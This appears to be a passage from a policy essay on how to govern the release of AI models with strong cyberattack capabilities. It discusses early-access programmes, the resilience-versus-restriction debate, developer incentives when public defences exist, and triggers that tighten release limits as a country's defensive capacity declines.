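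A sensible policy would probably apply different rules to different harms. For catastrophic harms that cross borders, the weakest country that could start one should set the limit. For ordinary cybercrime, a developer could release the model widely, withhold the most dangerous functions from unverified users in every country, and direct aid to the places that stop the fewest attacks. Verifying users instead of countries would let the clinic in B qualify for those functions.

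### Who got early access to Mythos Preview

In Project Glasswing, a developer chose who got a powerful model first. On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 partners in more than 15 countries to the original 50 or so. Many of the new partners came from industries that had been poorly represented in the first group, such as power, water and healthcare.

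Anthropic chose organisations rather than countries. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, and for most of them Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Starting with those organisations protects the most people per partner. It also favours large suppliers over those in small countries, since a water company in a country of five million can't have 100 million people depending on it. Organisations with weak security need help most but are the least likely to meet the requirements.

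Fifteen countries are about 8% of the United Nations' members. People elsewhere still benefit when a partner fixes software they use, although by late May far fewer flaws had been fixed than found. Developments Today's *Defensive AI is advancing, but access is uneven*, which summarises Rest of World's reporting, notes that these fixes may not reach customised systems, including those that governments commissioned to avoid depending on foreign suppliers. Most governments and central banks had no access at first. The article also warns that well-protected companies remain exposed through weaker suppliers and payment systems abroad. This is the same effect as harm spreading from B to A.

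Organisations outside the first group were eager for access. According to *India fintechs scramble for access to Anthropic Mythos*, the head of one Indian payments company called it "a race against time for startups like us" and wanted to test the company's platform for weaknesses. This demand doesn't show that exclusion caused harm. Establishing that would require comparing break-ins at similar organisations with and without the model.

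The head start was also short. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. But GLM-5.3 came out in August, so partners who joined in June had less than three months before anyone could download a near-equivalent. By then Glasswing had reached about 200 organisations, which is at best roughly one in a thousand of the organisations, researchers and maintainers that Anthropic thinks will need the most advanced tools, since it puts their number in the hundreds of thousands.

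Access would not have been enough for many of the rest, because a ministry with a powerful model would gain little from it if it had nobody to install the fixes. Cyprus already requires an early warning within six hours of a cyber incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. But Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus urged to strengthen cyber defences as AI threats accelerate* (2026) describes a report recommending that the country make sure its institutions can act on those warnings. Jili's *The Mythos of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) likewise considers access to frontier AI together with institutional capacity.

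Smaller countries could make up for some of this by working together. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats, do middle powers have agency?* (2026) draws on earlier cyber crises to make this point about middle powers, states with some international influence but less than the United States or China. Several governments could, for instance, share a team that tests software they all use. They could also apply for early access as a group, which would help them meet a threshold of 100 million people.

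OpenAI has tried a version of the third rule. Its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support, which OpenAI wants defenders to use within six months. It gives priority to organisations with few resources, such as water companies, local governments and community banks. Training matters because a model alone may only give an overworked technician a longer list of problems.

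OpenAI's programme starts in the United States, with partner countries to follow. Within the United States, it directs the money to weak defenders, but the order in which countries get help depends on where the company is based and which partnerships it has. A poor country without a partnership may get nothing. Much of the $1 billion is access to OpenAI's own products, so the aid may cost the company less than that and leave recipients dependent on one supplier when the subsidy ends.

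### The dispute between resilience and restriction

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan would put most of the effort into resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they respond to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their view that AI will change the economy slowly but thinks its risks are different. New abilities emerge that even developers didn't expect, and Thompson believes this justifies unusual government action, including keeping some products off the market.

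They object to restriction mainly because it depends on a single barrier. If a new technique makes training much cheaper, that barrier fails everywhere at once, and the damage is worse if nobody has prepared. Better defences work whatever the source of the attack. They also expect restrictions to grow, because keeping a capability scarce for years would eventually mean licensing models, banning open weights and perhaps limiting where researchers may travel. They therefore ask supporters of restriction where they would stop.

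Their best historical example is the fuzzer, a program that feeds unusual inputs to software until something breaks. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no person could match. Although they were free to everyone, they became mainly a defensive tool, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because someone usually still needs skill to turn a flaw found by a fuzzer into an attack, whereas Mythos Preview could build complex attacks on its own. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that the early internet was a bad time for defenders, when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

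The case for restriction is that institutions adapt too slowly, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede much of it. Resilience requires legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate and information to reach thousands of local organisations. They judge that the American government is poor at this and that its record on resilience so far is underwhelming. By contrast, a restriction may require only one presidential order. Many other countries have fewer specialists and less money than the United States, and most of the 24 governments in the World Internet Conference's study lack an established way even to learn about AI incidents.

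The two sides disagree less about cybersecurity than they seem to. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access may help in the short run and that giving defenders more time is useful. But they insist that restriction gains only a few months, roughly the adaptation buffer, and that governments must spend those months preparing. The remaining disagreement is about what a country can finish in that time. It can push out automatic software updates and remove forgotten access keys, but it can't replace every old hospital computer or train thousands of technicians.

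Their argument is weaker for biological weapons, where a single failure could kill a great many people. It relies on the later steps of an attack being difficult, such as getting materials and equipment and acquiring practical skill. Controls on materials are worth having, but DNA screening still has large gaps, and recent models give better laboratory advice than those of 2025. Until the controls work, restricting the most dangerous biological help from AI models gives many countries protection they can't provide in any other way.

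Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, gives governments a selfish reason to invest in resilience. He measures the value of AI by its benefits minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. By this measure, a country that adopts advanced AI late but handles incidents well could overtake one that adopted it earlier. In the two-country example, improving country B's defences turns its loss of 1 a year into a gain of 2, with no change to the model.

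Jackson also draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. AI agents add complexity and speed. If Perrow is right, keeping models away from criminals won't remove the need for resilience, because honest users will cause accidents too. Jackson's scenarios are hypothetical and assume that AI brings large benefits, so they only show how resilience could decide which country does best.

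### When developers count on public defences

If strong public defences allow a looser limit, taxpayers may end up paying for a developer's risks. Commey describes the incentive with a simple formula:

*developer's payoff = profit − χ × total harm*

Here χ (chi) is the share of the harm that the developer bears, for example through lawsuits or a damaged reputation. Society as a whole bears all of it. When the developer in the example releases its model in both countries, the total harm is 10, equal to the total gains. Suppose the developer receives 3 of those gains and bears 10% of the harm (χ = 0.1). Its payoff is 3 − 1 = 2, so it releases the model even though the two countries together have no net gain.

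Public spending can make this worse. When B improves its defences, the total harm falls from 10 to 5.5. If the developer responds by weakening its safeguards, and attacks on both countries rise by 80%, the harm rises to 9.9. The public pays for the improvement, and the developer keeps most of the benefit by spending less on safety.

This isn't a reason to ignore public defences. Carmakers count on ambulances, and a limit that assumed no hospitals or police existed would forbid many useful things. The remedy is to control how the defences count:

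- Every developer should keep a minimum set of safeguards however good the public defences are. Strong defences could then justify wider access, but not the removal of those safeguards.
- An assessment should count only defences that exist and have passed a test, not ones that a government has promised.
- Developers should pay towards the defences they rely on, through a fee or through liability for harm. Either would raise the share of the harm that they bear.
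- A developer that relies on public defences should say so publicly and name them, so that the people who run them can object.

Voluntary aid such as OpenAI's billion dollars partly helps with the third of these, but a company can end it when profits fall, even if the model is still in use.

If each country's capacity to respond were assessed, a government that wants access for its companies would have a reason to exaggerate that capacity, and one that wants aid would have a reason to understate it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's earlier policy similarly gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly measures or even a pause. Unannounced exercises with outside observers are harder for governments to manipulate than a questionnaire.

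### When capacity decays after release

Gandhi and colleagues point out that their framework describes a country at one moment, although the conditions that make it resilient keep changing. A government may cut a laboratory's budget, or a cyber agency may lose its best staff. A limit based on last year's capacity can then be too loose, even if the model has not changed.

In the two-country example, the total gain depends on *u*, the share of attacks that B fails to stop:

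*total = 9 − 15u*

If B stops 70% of attacks, *u* is 0.3 and the total is 4.5. If B stops only 60%, the total is 3. Release in A alone would give 4, so it becomes the better option if B's rate falls by little more than three percentage points, to below about 67%. An assessor therefore has to know how close a country is to the point where the decision changes, as well as whether it passed.

Dated reviews can catch a slow decline. Anthropic has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with an extra analysis when it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model. It could add a short check of the outside defences on which a release depends. Even so, a six-month interval is more than twice the head start that Glasswing's June partners had, so reviews need to be combined with triggers that tighten a limit as soon as something specific happens. Suitable triggers might be:

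- an exercise in which the response takes longer than the harm;
- a fall in the share of hospitals that install urgent updates on time;
- the closure or loss of funding of a laboratory or agency named in the assessment;
- a real incident that responders failed to contain in time.

A trigger works best if the stricter limit applies unless someone shows that it is unnecessary. OpenAI now uses such a rule internally. When its monitoring system raises a highest-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. For a release, the default might be to limit a model's most dangerous functions to verified users within a day of the trigger, while leaving ordinary functions available to hospitals and others that rely on them. A quick, partial restriction is easier to accept when the evidence may be wrong.

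None of this works for open weights, because nobody can recall them. An open-weight release should therefore depend on the lowest capacity that a country is likely to have during the years the model remains useful. In the example, release in both countries is no longer worthwhile if B ever stops fewer than 40% of attacks. If B stops 70% today but could plausibly fall to 35% after a change of government, a developer could still offer the model as a hosted service and watch for the decline, whereas releasing the weights would mean relying on the next government to keep paying for the defences.
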